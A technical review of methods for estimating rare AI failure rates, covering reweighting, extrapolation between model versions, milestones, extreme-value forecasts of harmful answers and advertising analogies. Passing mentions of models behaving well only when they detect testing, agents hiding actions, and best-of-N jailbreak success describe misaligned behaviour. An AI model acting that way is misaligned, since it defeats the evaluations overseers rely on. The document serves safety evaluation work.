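The single-token tests have unusually good reference values. At every step of an ordinary run, the model outputs a probability for the token of interest, even if it then chooses another token. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate of the event's rate, and every run contributes to the estimate. For the rarest events, the error in the reference value was only about 1%.

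For single-token events with rates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, and outputs of 50 tokens, the method needed about 1,100 outputs on average to get within a factor of ten of the true rate 95% of the time. Ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Preparing each related model took another 38,400 outputs, plus training, but the method was still about 950 times more efficient with that preparation included. For 60 events with rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 10 million, 128 outputs were enough to get 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15 of the true rate.

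The gains were far smaller for combinations of tokens. Counting preparation, the method was at best 35 times more efficient than ordinary sampling for three tokens in a fixed order, and 11 times for three in any order. For combinations that occurred more than once in 13,000 outputs, ordinary sampling was more efficient. The method also needed more samples on the larger model, with about 1,450 for Gemma-2 compared with about 350 for GPT-2 on ten-token outputs. Real safety failures are probably more like combinations than single tokens, because they can take many forms and may need several things to happen. Yang and colleagues say that testing the method on realistic failures is difficult because precise reference rates are lacking.

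Some methods don't use a related model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) samples outputs through a chain of small changes. When Yang and colleagues compared this approach with their own, it was accurate for moderately rare events but recorded no events with rates below about 1 in 100,000. Liu and colleagues, who sample only from the original model, estimated an event with a reference rate of about 9 in 100,000. Two versions of their method gave estimates that were 13% and 30% too low.

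Long agent runs are harder for all methods that reweight outputs, because each weight is a product of one ratio per token. If each ratio is typically off by 10%, independently and in either direction, the weights typically vary by a factor of about two over 50 tokens, but by a factor of about 20,000 over 10,000 tokens. At that length, a few outputs would dominate the estimate. The weights used by Uesato and colleagues don't vary more as runs get longer, because they depend only on how the evaluator chose the starting condition.

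### Extrapolating along a path between models

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, estimate rare failure rates without reweighting. They blend the next-token scores of the original model with those of a less safe variant, creating a series of intermediate models that fail less often as the blend approaches the original. On a logarithmic scale, failure rates below 50% fall roughly along a straight line, so they measure the rate where failures are common, fit a line and extend it to the original model.

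They tested this on Qwen 3 4B, an open model, with requests from HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts. They kept the requests the model refused 100 times out of 100 and split them into two groups by whether it complied at least once in 100,000 runs. The method needed up to 30 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling to separate the two groups equally well.

The 30-fold saving therefore applies to ranking prompts, although the post's conclusion describes it as a saving in estimating the rate. If every estimate were 100 times too high, the ranking and the reported score would be the same. The true groups are also uncertain near the boundary. A request with a true compliance rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 63% chance of at least one compliant answer in 100,000 runs, so its group depends largely on chance. Pernice and Aranguri also report better results than importance sampling, but they drew the importance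 samples from the less safe variant without adjusting it to give more stable weights.

Amplify-Locate-Estimate (ALE), from Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, draws a similar line from a single point. Let $\alpha$ be a model's position on a path along which failures become more common, and $p_\alpha(y)$ its probability of writing output $y$. The failure rate $P(\alpha)$ is the sum of $p_\alpha(y)$ over all outputs that count as failures. Differentiating the logarithm of this sum gives

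$$\frac{d \ln P(\alpha)}{d\alpha} = \frac{\sum_{y\ \text{fails}} p_\alpha(y)\,s_\alpha(y)}{P(\alpha)}, \qquad s_\alpha(y) = \frac{d\ln p_\alpha(y)}{d\alpha}$$

The right-hand side is the average of $s_\alpha(y)$ over failures, and the two models' token probabilities are enough to calculate it for each one. One batch of failures therefore gives both the height of the curve and its slope. The method has three steps:

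1. Construct the path of models from two versions of the same model.
2. Sample a few outputs at many positions and measure how far each model's outputs have moved from those of the version at the start of the path. This needs no labels, and it helps to find a position $\alpha$ where failures are common but the curve has not yet started to flatten out.
3. Label about 1,000 outputs there. If $m$ of $n$ fail and their average $s$ is $\hat s$, estimate the rate at the target position $\beta$ as $\frac{m}{n}\,e^{-(\alpha-\beta)\hat s}$.

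For example, if 12% of outputs fail, the slope is 2 and the target is 4 units away, the estimate is $0.12 \times e^{-8}$, or about 4 in 100,000. If the slope should have been 2.2, the estimate is 2.2 times too high. Reichherzer and colleagues bound the total error by three terms:

$$\left|\ln\frac{\hat P(\beta)}{P(\beta)}\right| \;\le\; \left|\ln\frac{m/n}{P(\alpha)}\right| + (\alpha-\beta)\,|\hat s - s| + \frac{C\,(\alpha-\beta)^2}{2}$$

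Here $s$ is the true slope at $\alpha$, and $C$ is the most the curve bends anywhere between the two positions. More labels reduce the first two terms but not the third. The batch can show how much the curve bends at $\alpha$, but not further down, where failures are too rare to observe.

The failures in Reichherzer and colleagues' tests were security flaws in code written by versions of Qwen3-8B, such as comparing passwords in a way that leaks information through timing. A program or an automatic test checked whether each output failed. The researchers compared their estimates with direct counts for 41 targets, with rates down to a few in 100,000. Of the 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.4. For one set of targets, they also fitted a line through four points, much as Pernice and Aranguri do, with the same number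 of labels. The line's typical error was a factor of 2.11, compared with 1.35 for ALE.

These results depend on choices about what to include. Each of the 41 targets had at least five failures in its direct count, which excludes the rarest cases. ALE also gives no estimate if more than half of the batch fails. Reichherzer and colleagues added this rule after drawing the reference sample for a task on which the method would have overestimated two rates by factors of about 11 and 71. With those two included, the result would be 37 of 43. The estimates also depend heavily on the position on the path. In a test with 35 targets, moving one unit further towards common failures left only six estimates within a factor of three.

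### When the final model fails in its own way

ALE can also reweight the failures in its batch, so Reichherzer and colleagues could compare extrapolation and importance sampling on the same data. For their longer coding tasks, they found the target's failures by direct counting and checked how many of those programs had also appeared among the related models' failures. The table shows some of the results, where a ratio of 1 means the estimate equals the direct count.

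| Target | Failures in the direct count | Share also seen in related models | Extrapolated estimate, as a ratio | Reweighted estimate, as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, after 10 training steps | 21 in 175,104 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| File loading, after 8 steps | 5 in 50,000 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| File loading, after 9 steps | 8 in 100,000 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| Encryption, after 7 steps | 20 in 5,120 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
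| Key size, after 8 steps | 18 in 200,192 | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 |
| Text patterns, after 10 steps | 29 in 150,016 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

Reweighting is more accurate when the related models fail in the same ways as the target. It uses the target's own probability for each failure, so it doesn't matter whether the curve between the models is straight. But when the target's failures are missing from the batch, reweighting can be badly wrong. In the first row, it gives a rate nearly 80 times too low, with a 95% interval of only 0.008 to 0.02 times the direct count. In the second row, one unusual failure with a very large weight makes the estimate 11 times too high.

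Extrapolation seems to work better when failures are missing, but the file-loading task suggests that some of this was luck. Safety training had taught the model to use a secure loading function. All the failures in the direct counts after 8 and 9 steps used that function but failed the test because the program did not handle an error. The related models presumably failed mostly in the original way, by using the insecure function. If the line had correctly predicted how often that would still happen after 8 steps, the 50,000 direct runs should have contained about four examples, but they contained none. The extrapolated rate was probably too high for failures with the insecure function, and an unrelated failure happened to make up the difference.

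The extrapolation had matched the observed rate by luck, and one training step later it no longer did. The extrapolated rate fell from about 9 to about 1 in 100,000, while the observed rate fell only from 10 to 8. Safety training was still suppressing the original flaw but had little effect on the unhandled error. A line fitted where the original flaw dominates will therefore keep falling below the level at which the unhandled error persists.

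Some serious failures may have no suitable related model. The early agents that Uesato and colleagues used failed more often because they were less competent, so they are useful for studying crashes and falls. But an early version of a language model may be unable to carry out a complex cyberattack, so this failure would be rarer in it than in the final version. An equally capable model with less safety training is better for studying such failures, but it will not help with a failure that safety training introduced, such as behaving well only when the model can tell it is being tested.

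Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary tests alongside the guided ones and using the estimate from the ordinary tests if they produce at least several failures. This at most doubles the number of tests, and it protects against a predictor that has missed a fairly common failure. It offers little protection when the failure rate is 1 in 100,000, because several failures would take several hundred thousand ordinary tests. Ten thousand ordinary tests without a failure would only show that the total failure rate, including any failure that the related models never produce, is probably below 3 in 10,000.

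## Experiments that build a rare rate from commoner parts of the same behaviour

If no related model fails in the relevant way, an evaluator can study the final model by measuring more common events that lead up to the failure. For example, an agent may often complete individual steps of a dangerous task but almost never finish it. An evaluator can also sometimes measure the probability that a prompt will produce a harmful answer, even if it has never produced one. These methods don't need data from other categories, so they are the baseline that an estimate based on such data has to beat.

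### Multiplying success rates step by step

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the milestone method in 2024 for estimating dangerous capabilities. The evaluator divides a task into $k$ steps, or milestones, and starts the agent at each one as if it had already completed the earlier ones. The estimate is the product of the success rates:

$$P(\text{task}) = P(M_1)\prod_{i=1}^{k-1} P(M_{i+1}\mid M_i)$$

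Here $M_i$ means that the agent has completed step $i$. If it completes each of three steps 20% of the time, the estimate is $0.2^3$, or 0.8%.

With 100 runs per step, the relative standard error of that estimate is about 35%. With the same budget, an evaluator could run the whole task about 240 times, stopping each run at its first failure. About two of those runs would succeed, giving a relative standard error of about 72%. The advantage of testing steps separately grows as the task gets harder. An agent that completes each of six steps 15% of the time finishes the task about once in 88,000 runs. Estimating that rate with a relative standard error of 30% takes about 2,350 single-step runs, or about 975,000 whole-task runs.

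In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) proved that with equal numbers of runs, the product of the step success rates never has a larger variance than a direct count. They compared the two methods on ten tasks, mostly from the AI-assistant benchmark GAIA, using GPT-4o as the main agent. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and each step 100 times, starting later steps from the agent's own successful runs.

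The result depended on what counted as success. When the agent had to submit the right answer to every step in order, the success rate from full runs fell outside the method's 97.5% interval for only one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer mattered, it fell outside for seven, and the milestone estimates were consistently too low.

### Why the product comes out too low

The product of the step success rates covers only the planned route, so it misses runs where the agent finishes the task another way. If an agent completes the three steps in order 0.8% of the time and gets the same result another way 2% of the time, the true rate is 2.8%, or 3.5 times the estimate, and more runs will not correct the error. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a crossword, which people can solve in any order. They chose tasks whose steps depend on each other, so the bias is probably worse for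 open-ended work such as debugging a large program.

Multiplying the steps' success rates can also fail when a hidden condition decides the whole attempt, as *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. If everything works in 10% of attempts and nothing works in the rest, each of two steps tested from a fresh start succeeds 10% of the time. The product is 1%, but the true rate at which both succeed is 10%. Starting the second step from the agent's own successful runs of the first fixes this only if the saved state preserves the hidden condition.

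Phuong and colleagues also had a fallback for steps that the agent never completes. The agent suggests several actions, and a human expert goes through them from most to least probable and picks the first useful one. If that is the $i$-th suggestion, the evaluator multiplies the estimate by $1/(i(i+1))$. Even if the expert always picks the first suggestion, each step halves the estimate, so ten trivial steps reduce it to about 1 in 1,000 for an agent that would almost always succeed. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were always too low and had little correlation with the true rates.

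Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with agents from 2025 or 2026. Current agents are far more capable than GPT-4o and probably find more routes that an evaluator did not plan for, which would increase the bias.

### A record with no successes at any step

If an agent fails every test at every step, the milestone estimate is zero, but the results still give an upper bound on the rate. Suppose the agent fails ten times at each of four steps. The rule that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use then gives a chance of at most about 1 in 16,600 of passing all four in a row, with 97.5% confidence. Forty failed runs of the whole task would only show that the rate is below 8.8%.

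In real use an agent may try many times, and then the risk depends on what it loses when it fails. If it makes $B$ attempts at single steps, each with a small success probability $p$, its chance of finishing is about

$$B\,p^k \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{(Bp)^k}{k!}$$

The first formula applies if every failure sends the agent back to the start, and the second applies if the agent keeps its progress. With ten failures at each of four steps, an evaluator can promise a completion risk of at most 1% for up to 169 attempts in the first case (185 with a computer-assisted calculation), but only 10 in the second.

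Both promises assume that the agent never does better in use than it did from the prepared starting points, regardless of what happened earlier. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the test does not check this assumption. AISI's agents show how it can fail, since later agents found and used files that earlier ones had left behind.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

For failures that consist of a single harmful answer, Anthropic's forecasting method uses the fact that some prompts are much more likely than others to produce such an answer. These failures have no separate steps whose probabilities could be multiplied.

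1. Draw $m$ prompts from $D$ and measure the probability $p$ that each one produces the failure.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the line $\ln S(\psi) = u - v\psi$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$.
4. To forecast the riskiest of $n$ prompts, set $S$ to $1/n$. The forecast score is $Q(n) = (\ln n + u)/v$, which corresponds to a probability of $e^{-e^{-Q(n)}}$.

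The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that under fairly general conditions the far end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. The method assumes the Gumbel shape. Every tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same factor, where $p$ is the original probability. The table shows an invented case in which that factor is 0.7 and the evaluator has tested 1,000 prompts.

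| Riskiest prompt in | $-\ln p$ | Probability of failure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% | measured |
| 1,000 | 7 | 0.09% | measured |
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 0.7% | extrapolated |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 3.2% | extrapolated |

If the same line describes all prompts, the average failure rate in this example is about 6 in a million. Nearly two thirds of that rate comes from the riskiest thousandth of prompts, and a test of 1,000 prompts contains only about one of these. Running each of the 1,000 prompts once would have about a 0.6% chance of producing a failure.

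Measuring a probability of 0.005% by repeated sampling would take tens of thousands of runs for that prompt alone. Anthropic therefore mostly measured the exact probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a revealing keyword within it, which takes a single pass through the model. A model can give the same information with many different wordings, so this probability is lower than the risk of a harmful answer.

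The tests covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Anthropic's researchers fitted lines to samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked the forecasts against much larger sets of prompts. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The errors below were averaged on a logarithmic scale, then converted to factors.

| Quantity forecast | Error of the line | Error of the bell curve |
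|---|---|---|
| Risk of the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of prompts above a set level of risk | 6 to 7 times | 2,000 to 11,000 times |
| Chance of any failure, forecast from 1,000 prompts | 20 times | 320 times |

Most forecasts came within a factor of ten (72% for the worst prompt across all settings), but the average error was a factor of 50 because a minority missed by far more. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku did use repeated sampling, and its typical error for the worst prompt was a factor of only 1.5. But with 100 to 500 answers per prompt, that test could hardly detect probabilities below 1 in 500, so it provides little evidence about rarer failures.

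The extrapolations went up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Anthropic expects the method to extend to billions of prompts, since that takes only a slightly longer line on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is six orders of magnitude, and nobody has checked a forecast over that distance.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu et al., 2026) instead extrapolates over repeated attempts at the same request. It assumes that an attack's success rates on different harmful requests follow a beta distribution, the same family that partial pooling uses. The share of requests that still resist after $N$ attempts then falls in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the distribution's first parameter. If 40% of requests have produced a harmful answer after 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4,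 the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 76%. The paper's forecasts for 1,000 attempts, made from 100 attempts per request, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. However, $\alpha$ is estimated from how observed successes are spread over the requests, so the method can't be used until some attacks succeed.

### When the line forecasts too much or too little

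Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, identified the sources of error in Anthropic's line. Fitting a line to a few extreme values makes the forecast for the worst prompt too high on average. Apart from a scale factor, the size of this bias depends only on how many values the evaluator fits and how far the line extends. With ten values, the bias is positive for deployments up to 10,000 times the size of the test. The true curve may also bend away from the line, which adds to the bias if very risky prompts are rarer than the line implies and partly cancels it if they are more common. An upward bias is consistent with Anthropic's results, in which only 34% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were too low.

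However, the forecast can be far too low when the test contains no example of a rare and especially risky kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum built this situation into a small grid world, where a simulated agent has to reach a goal without stepping on traps. About 0.15% of the layouts are full of traps. A test of 100 layouts has an 86% chance of including none of these, while a deployment of 2,000 contains three on average. A line fitted to the harmless layouts gives no information about the trap-filled ones. In an illustration with a language model, where the failure was revealing a secret password, the line predicted a 35% chance of failure for the worst of about 2,000 prompts, but the actual chance was 93%.

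Serious failures may well arise only on rare kinds of prompt. If only 1 prompt in 10,000 gives an agent a chance to hide its actions, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including no such prompts. Its ten highest scores would then measure some other, milder risk.

Schwarzer and Niekum also trained the model itself so that its failures would follow the line more closely. On the password task, this cut the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold, which made the error itself roughly eight times smaller. Training the same small model directly to keep the secret cut the squared error less than 20-fold, and both kinds of training made leaks extremely unlikely. A model can also become more predictable by getting worse. In one run without a safeguard, the worst prompt's leak probability rose from 93% to 98% while the forecast became accurate, so the researchers blocked updates that would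 raise any prompt's risk. Their training data included the rare attacks, so it is not clear that the method would help with a kind of failure the developer has never seen.

### Levels of severity in place of steps

Højmark and colleagues point out that the milestone method resembles subset simulation, which engineers use to estimate small failure probabilities. Subset simulation replaces the steps with increasing thresholds on a score, such as response length. Any response longer than 20,000 tokens is also longer than 1,000, so by definition no failure can skip a threshold. The milestone method has to assume that no failure skips a step, and its estimate is biased when one does.

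*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies this to models without access to their internals. Its method, RareTrap, estimates how often a model produces an extremely long or endlessly repetitive response.

1. Draw 1,000 random prompts and record the length of each response.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest responses. The shortest of these responses sets the first level, which a random prompt reaches with a probability of about 0.1.
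3. Make small random changes to the kept prompts, rejecting any change that drops below the level, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. Repeat until at least a tenth of the current prompts reach the target length. The estimate is 0.1 for each completed level, multiplied together, times the share that reach the target.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the levels were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, and 23.3% of the last set reached the target of 6,000. The estimated chance of reaching the target is therefore $0.1^3 \times 0.233$, or about 2.3 in 10,000. This estimate took 3,700 queries, and the same number of random prompts would produce fewer than one such response on average. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort, the estimated chance of reaching 20,000 tokens was 1.3%, and the estimate took 1,900 queries.

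Each further factor of ten takes only 900 more queries, so estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 4,600. If all the prompts were independent, the relative error would be about 21%. It is larger in practice because each new set is derived from 100 prompts and resembles them. Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four cases, and in each case the average of five runs fell within the 95% range of the direct count. They claim accuracy only for the range of rates that these comparisons cover.

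The prompts are a bigger problem. RareTrap uses a small language model's vocabulary to turn 200 random numbers into 40 tokens. This makes the distribution exact and reproducible, but the prompts are hardly typical of what people write. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts sent to Claude. Choosing a different small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the rates as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

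Length also has a natural scale, which most serious failures lack. To use levels for deception, someone would have to grade how close each harmless response came to being deceptive, and the failure would have to be more likely at higher grades. If a model goes straight from an ordinary response to the failure, the last factor in the product is as small as the original rate, so the levels don't make the rate any easier to estimate.

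### Scoring estimates of very small probabilities

To compare such methods, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a score with an adjustable balance between estimates that are too high and too low. For a true probability $q$ and an estimate $\hat q$, the loss is

$$B(q,\hat q) = \int_q^{\hat q} \frac{t-q}{(t+\varepsilon)^{c}}\,dt$$

The exponent $c$ sets the balance, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The score is proper, which means an estimator minimises its expected loss by reporting its actual estimate. Dividing the loss by $q^{2-c}$ makes a given relative error produce about the same loss at a probability of 1 in 100,000 as at 1 in a billion. The table shows this divided loss for errors of a factor of ten, with $\varepsilon = 0$.

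| Exponent $c$ | Loss if ten times too high | Loss if ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equivalent to squared error) | 40.5 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 6.7 |

An evaluator scored by squared error would therefore be rewarded for guessing low. An exponent of 2 suits an evaluator who is mainly worried about missing a danger. The penalty for an estimate of exactly zero depends on $\varepsilon$, which the evaluator also has to choose.

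The choice of $c$ can change which method scores best. The paper tested several methods on three small language models, estimating how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice. The true probabilities, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, came from about 4.3 billion random inputs. One method climbs through levels of a score, as subset simulation does, but varies the model's internal activations instead of its prompts. Another recombines parts of different activations as if they were independent, and tends to overestimate. With $c$ at 1.5, the first method did better on two of the models and tied on the third, but with $c$ at 2, the second did better. Methods that search for inputs that trigger the token often found none for the rarest targets, so they estimated zero.

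### Supplying the level for a shared model

A head on a shared encoder can rank prompts by risk, but it needs observed failures to set its constant $b$. Some of the methods above can estimate a rate from data with no complete failures, though each needs other evidence instead.

| Method | What the evaluator must observe | When the estimate is badly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones | Successes at every step, but none at the whole task | Too low if the agent has other routes |
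| Line through the riskiest prompts | A measurable probability for at least ten prompts, but no failures | Too low if the test lacks a risky kind of prompt |
| Levels of severity | Failures among prompts already close to the threshold | Unreliable if the score does not lead up to the failure |
| Beta model of repeated attempts | Failures on some requests | Unreliable if success rates do not follow a beta distribution |

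For harmful answers, fitting a line through the riskiest prompts is the best candidate for estimating a rare rate, if the evaluator can read the model's probabilities and draws the prompts from real use. Milestones can serve the same purpose for an agent's task that has only one practical route. RareTrap's published rates are unsuitable because they come from artificial prompts.

To fit the head to an estimated rate $\hat\mu$, the evaluator adds $\ln(\hat\mu/\bar p)$ to $b$, where $\bar p$ is the head's current average prediction. This makes the average match the new rate without changing the ranking. If the head predicts 1 in 1,000 on average and the line gives 6 in a million, the correction is about −5.1. Any error in the rate carries over to the predictions. In Anthropic's tests, the forecast chance of any failure was typically off by a factor of 20. That chance is roughly proportional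 to the rate while it is small, so a rate borrowed from other categories would have to be more accurate than that to be worth using.

The shared model could help the extrapolation in return. Only the ten riskiest prompts determine the line, so Anthropic suggests saving runs by abandoning prompts that are unlikely to be among them. A head trained on other categories could identify the likely ones before any sampling starts. But if the head lacks a feature that matters for the target, it will discard the prompts that should have set the slope, and the forecast will be too low.

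## Records from advertising and drug safety

Advertisers estimate how likely people are to buy something using data on clicks, which are far more common than purchases. Drug companies look for uncommon side effects using data on related ones. Both have done this for years, and advertisers can check their predictions within days, when the purchases come in.

### Clicks and purchases

Ma, Zhao and colleagues at Alibaba built the best-known advertising model from the logs of Taobao, the company's shopping site, and described it in *Entire Space Multi-Task Model* (2018). The logs covered 8.95 billion impressions (showings of an item to a user), 324 million clicks and 1.77 million purchases. Users clicked on 3.6% of impressions and bought something after 0.55% of clicks, or about one purchase per 5,000 impressions.

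The obvious way to predict purchases is to train a network on the clicked impressions. But this uses only about 4% of the data, and the network then has to make predictions for all impressions, most of which are unlike those that people click on. The Entire Space Multi-Task Model (ESMM) instead uses the identity

$$P(\text{click and purchase} \mid x) = P(\text{click} \mid x) \times P(\text{purchase} \mid \text{click}, x)$$

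1. A shared table of embeddings turns each user, item and other attribute into a list of numbers. It holds most of the model's parameters and does the job of a shared encoder.
2. One network uses these numbers to predict the chance of a click, and another predicts the chance of a purchase after a click.
3. The model multiplies the two predictions.
4. Training minimises the log loss for clicks plus the log loss for the product, both over all impressions. No part of the loss applies to the purchase network's output alone.

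One could also train separate models for clicks and for clicks followed by purchases, then divide the second prediction by the first. But click probabilities are small, so the ratio is unstable and can exceed 1.

Ma and colleagues tested these designs on a public sample of 84 million impressions with 18,000 purchases. Each score below is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

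| Model | Purchase after a click | Click and purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase network trained on clicks only | 66.0% | 62.1% |
| Two separate models, one divided by the other | 67.6% | 63.6% |
| ESMM without shared embeddings | 68.3% | 64.4% |
| ESMM | 68.6% | 65.3% |

Most of the improvement came from multiplying the two predictions and training on all impressions. Sharing the embeddings added only 0.3 points for purchases after a click and 0.9 for the combined event.

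A replication at Twitter found a different split. *An Analysis Of Entire Space Multi-Task Models For Post-Click Conversion Prediction* (O'Brien, Liu and colleagues, 2021) predicted installations of advertised apps, using more than 5 billion impressions and several million installations. It scored models by log loss, which also penalises predictions that are too high or too low overall. ESMM did about 1.2% better than separate networks for clicks and installations. Sharing the lower layers without ESMM's joint training did just as well (1.3%), so the two gains weren't additive. A single network that predicted installations directly from all impressions, without using clicks, did 2% worse than the separate networks.

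### Why the purchase rates came out too high

Neither set of results shows whether ESMM's purchase network gives the right rate. In *ESCM2*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2022) compared the network's average prediction over all impressions with the observed share of clicks that led to a purchase. They used Alibaba's public data and logs from an industrial recommender system, and also tested two corrections.

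| Test data | Observed purchases per click | ESMM | First correction | Second correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba public data | 0.56% | 1.13% | 0.60% | 0.59% |
| Industrial logs | 4.1% | 16.4% | 12.9% | 11.9% |

ESMM's estimates were two to four times the observed rates, and the real error is probably larger. Nobody can observe whether a user who didn't click would have bought the item after clicking, but people are presumably more likely to click on things they might buy. If so, the observed rate is an upper limit on the true average over all impressions, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) note in a journal version of the work, *Entire Space Counterfactual Learning for Reliable Content Recommendations*.

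Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that ESMM must overestimate the purchase rate after a click. A well-trained model gets the average click rate and the average rate of clicks with purchases right, but the average of a ratio can be much higher than the ratio of the averages. Suppose the model predicts click rates of 1% and 9% for two impressions, and a 0.05% chance of a click and purchase for both. The implied purchase rates after a click are 5% and 0.6%, which average 2.8%, but dividing the average chance of a click and purchase by the average click rate gives 1%.

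The proof assumes that the predicted chance of a click and purchase is independent of the predicted chance of a click. This assumption is strange because it implies that purchases after a click are less likely wherever clicks are more likely. The proof also assumes that clicks go with a higher chance of purchase, and an accurate model could not satisfy both conditions. I would therefore rely on the measurements rather than the proof.

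A simpler explanation is that training barely constrains the purchase network where clicks are rare. If an impression has a 1% chance of a click, doubling the predicted purchase rate from 1% to 2% changes the product of the two rates from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, which hardly affects the loss. The purchase network can therefore be badly wrong on such impressions while the product stays nearly right on average.

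An AI evaluator would face the same problem with a failure that happens in two steps, such as an agent reaching the internet and then attacking someone. If agents rarely reach the internet in testing, the evaluator's model could estimate the overall rate of attacks correctly and still overestimate the chance of an attack once an agent is online by a factor of two. The error would matter only if the developer later gave agents internet access routinely.

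### Correcting the purchase rate

The first correction adds a loss for the purchase network itself:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{clicked } x} \frac{\ell(\hat p_{\text{purchase}}(x),\, z)}{\hat p_{\text{click}}(x)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of impressions, and $z$ is 1 if the user bought the item. If a user clicks on an impression that had a 2% chance of a click, it counts 50 times, to stand in for the 49 similar ones that nobody clicked on. This is importance sampling again, and as usual, very small probabilities produce very large weights. It also needs accurate click probabilities. The second correction adds a network that predicts the purchase loss on every impression, and uses the clicked impressions to correct those predictions. This correction removes the bias if either the click probabilities or the predicted losses are accurate.

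On the public data, both corrections removed more than 90% of the measured excess. On the industrial logs, the corrected estimates were still about three times too high, but much of that excess may come from how Wang and colleagues sampled the training data. They discarded many negative examples, and purchases followed 9.5% of clicks in the training data compared with 4.1% in the test data. If the sampling explains that difference, adjusting the odds for it would lower the corrected estimates to between 5% and 6%. O'Brien and colleagues also discarded negative examples, but gave the remaining ones extra weight to keep the overall rate correct.

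Wang and colleagues then tried the first correction on real users of Alipay, a payment service. In a six-day test with about 2.2 million visitors to an insurance page, it led to 2.8% more orders than ESMM, although the daily difference ranged from −9.8% to +9.1%. Orders also increased in two other tests. These increases suggest that the service showed people more suitable items, but they don't show that the predicted rates were accurate.

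Later work has changed the correction. *DCMT* (2023) extends it to all impressions, clicked or not, and *On Predicting Post-Click Conversion Rate via Counterfactual Inference* (2025) adds a loss on generated outcomes for items that users did not click. *ESMC* (2023) reports another mismatch between true and estimated probabilities when the model includes an action between the click and the purchase. Estimates for a longer chain of steps towards an AI failure could have similar problems.

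The most useful recent test concerns a different source of error, the delay between an advertisement and a purchase. In *MTL-MHOL*, Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues (2026) predicted purchases within 12 days of an advertisement, using data from the advertising company Criteo. The true rate was about 4.9%, and ESMM's average prediction was off by 3.3 percentage points, mainly because of the delay. People who buy quickly enter the training data at once, while recent viewers who haven't bought anything stay out until the 12 days are over, so the data contain too many buyers.

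Tejera Vicente and colleagues designed a network with separate heads for four periods after the advertisement, which cut the error to 0.26 points. They also tried changing only the constant term of a plain single-head network. The table shows how much each model reduced the log loss compared with predicting the average rate for everyone.

| Model | Reduction in log loss |
|---|---|
| Plain network | 28.9% |
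| Plain network with an added click head | 29.5% |
| ESMM | 30.2% |
| Plain network with a corrected constant | 36.7% |
| Heads for four periods, with an added click head | 36.7% |

Correcting one number improved the plain network far more than using click data did. Tejera Vicente and colleagues did not try this correction on ESMM. They regard the result as a best case because it used the final outcomes for the last day of training, which an advertiser would not yet have known.

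### What advertisers have that evaluators lack

Purchases are a small share of impressions, but Alibaba's data contain 1.77 million of them, enough to measure the average purchase rate to within about 0.2%. The data are sparse only because they are spread over 48 million users and 23.5 million items, which leaves almost no data on any particular combination of user and item. Advertisers therefore need click data to rank impressions, and can estimate the average rate by counting purchases. Their record is good evidence that common events can improve a ranking, but it doesn't show how to estimate the rate of a failure that has happened only twice.

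ESMM also requires every purchase to follow a click. Some AI failures have a similar structure, since an agent can't attack an outside company over the internet without first getting online. But helping with malware is not a step toward deception, so an evaluator could not multiply those two rates. Even when a failure does have steps, the estimate will be too low if the agent can skip them by taking another route, as Højmark and colleagues found with milestones.

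Advertisers can't make a random sample of users click, but evaluators can start an agent at the second step and see what it does. Starting there removes most of the selection problem behind ESMM's bias, provided the prepared starting point resembles the situations agents reach by themselves.

### Side effects grouped by body system

A clinical trial may record dozens of kinds of side effect, and some will be more common among treated patients purely by chance. Berry and Berry (2004), in *Accounting for multiplicities in assessing drug safety*, proposed a model to deal with this. It has three levels, from lowest to highest: the individual side effect, such as a rash; the body system it belongs to, such as the skin; and the collection of all body systems.

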